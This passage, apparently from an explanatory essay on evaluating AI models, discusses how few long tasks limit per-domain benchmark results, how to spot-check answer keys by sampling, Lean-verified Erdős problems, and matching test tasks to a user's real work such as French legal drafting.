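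Realistic tasks make it harder to measure a model's strengths by subject, because they take so long to write and grade that tests include few of them. Artificial Analysis now divides its main index into knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and most of the tests in the first three use long tasks instead of exam questions. One of the science tests has 70 tasks in five domains, or 14 per domain. Each model attempts every task three times, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make up for the small number of tasks. The results are usable for science as a whole but mostly not for individual domains.

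Specialists have to check the answer key, but they can start with a sample. If they review 100 random questions from a category and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. If they find ten errors, the evaluator should review the rest or drop the category. The Erdős problems don't need an answer key because they are stated in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, so a program can verify each proof. People still have to check that the Lean version states the original problem correctly.

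Finally, the questions should resemble the work the model will do, in format as well as topic. A French law firm that wants help with drafting would learn more from 250 checked drafting tasks in French law than from all 1,534 of MMLU's Professional Law questions. It might need even fewer tasks to compare two models, since both would do the same ones.
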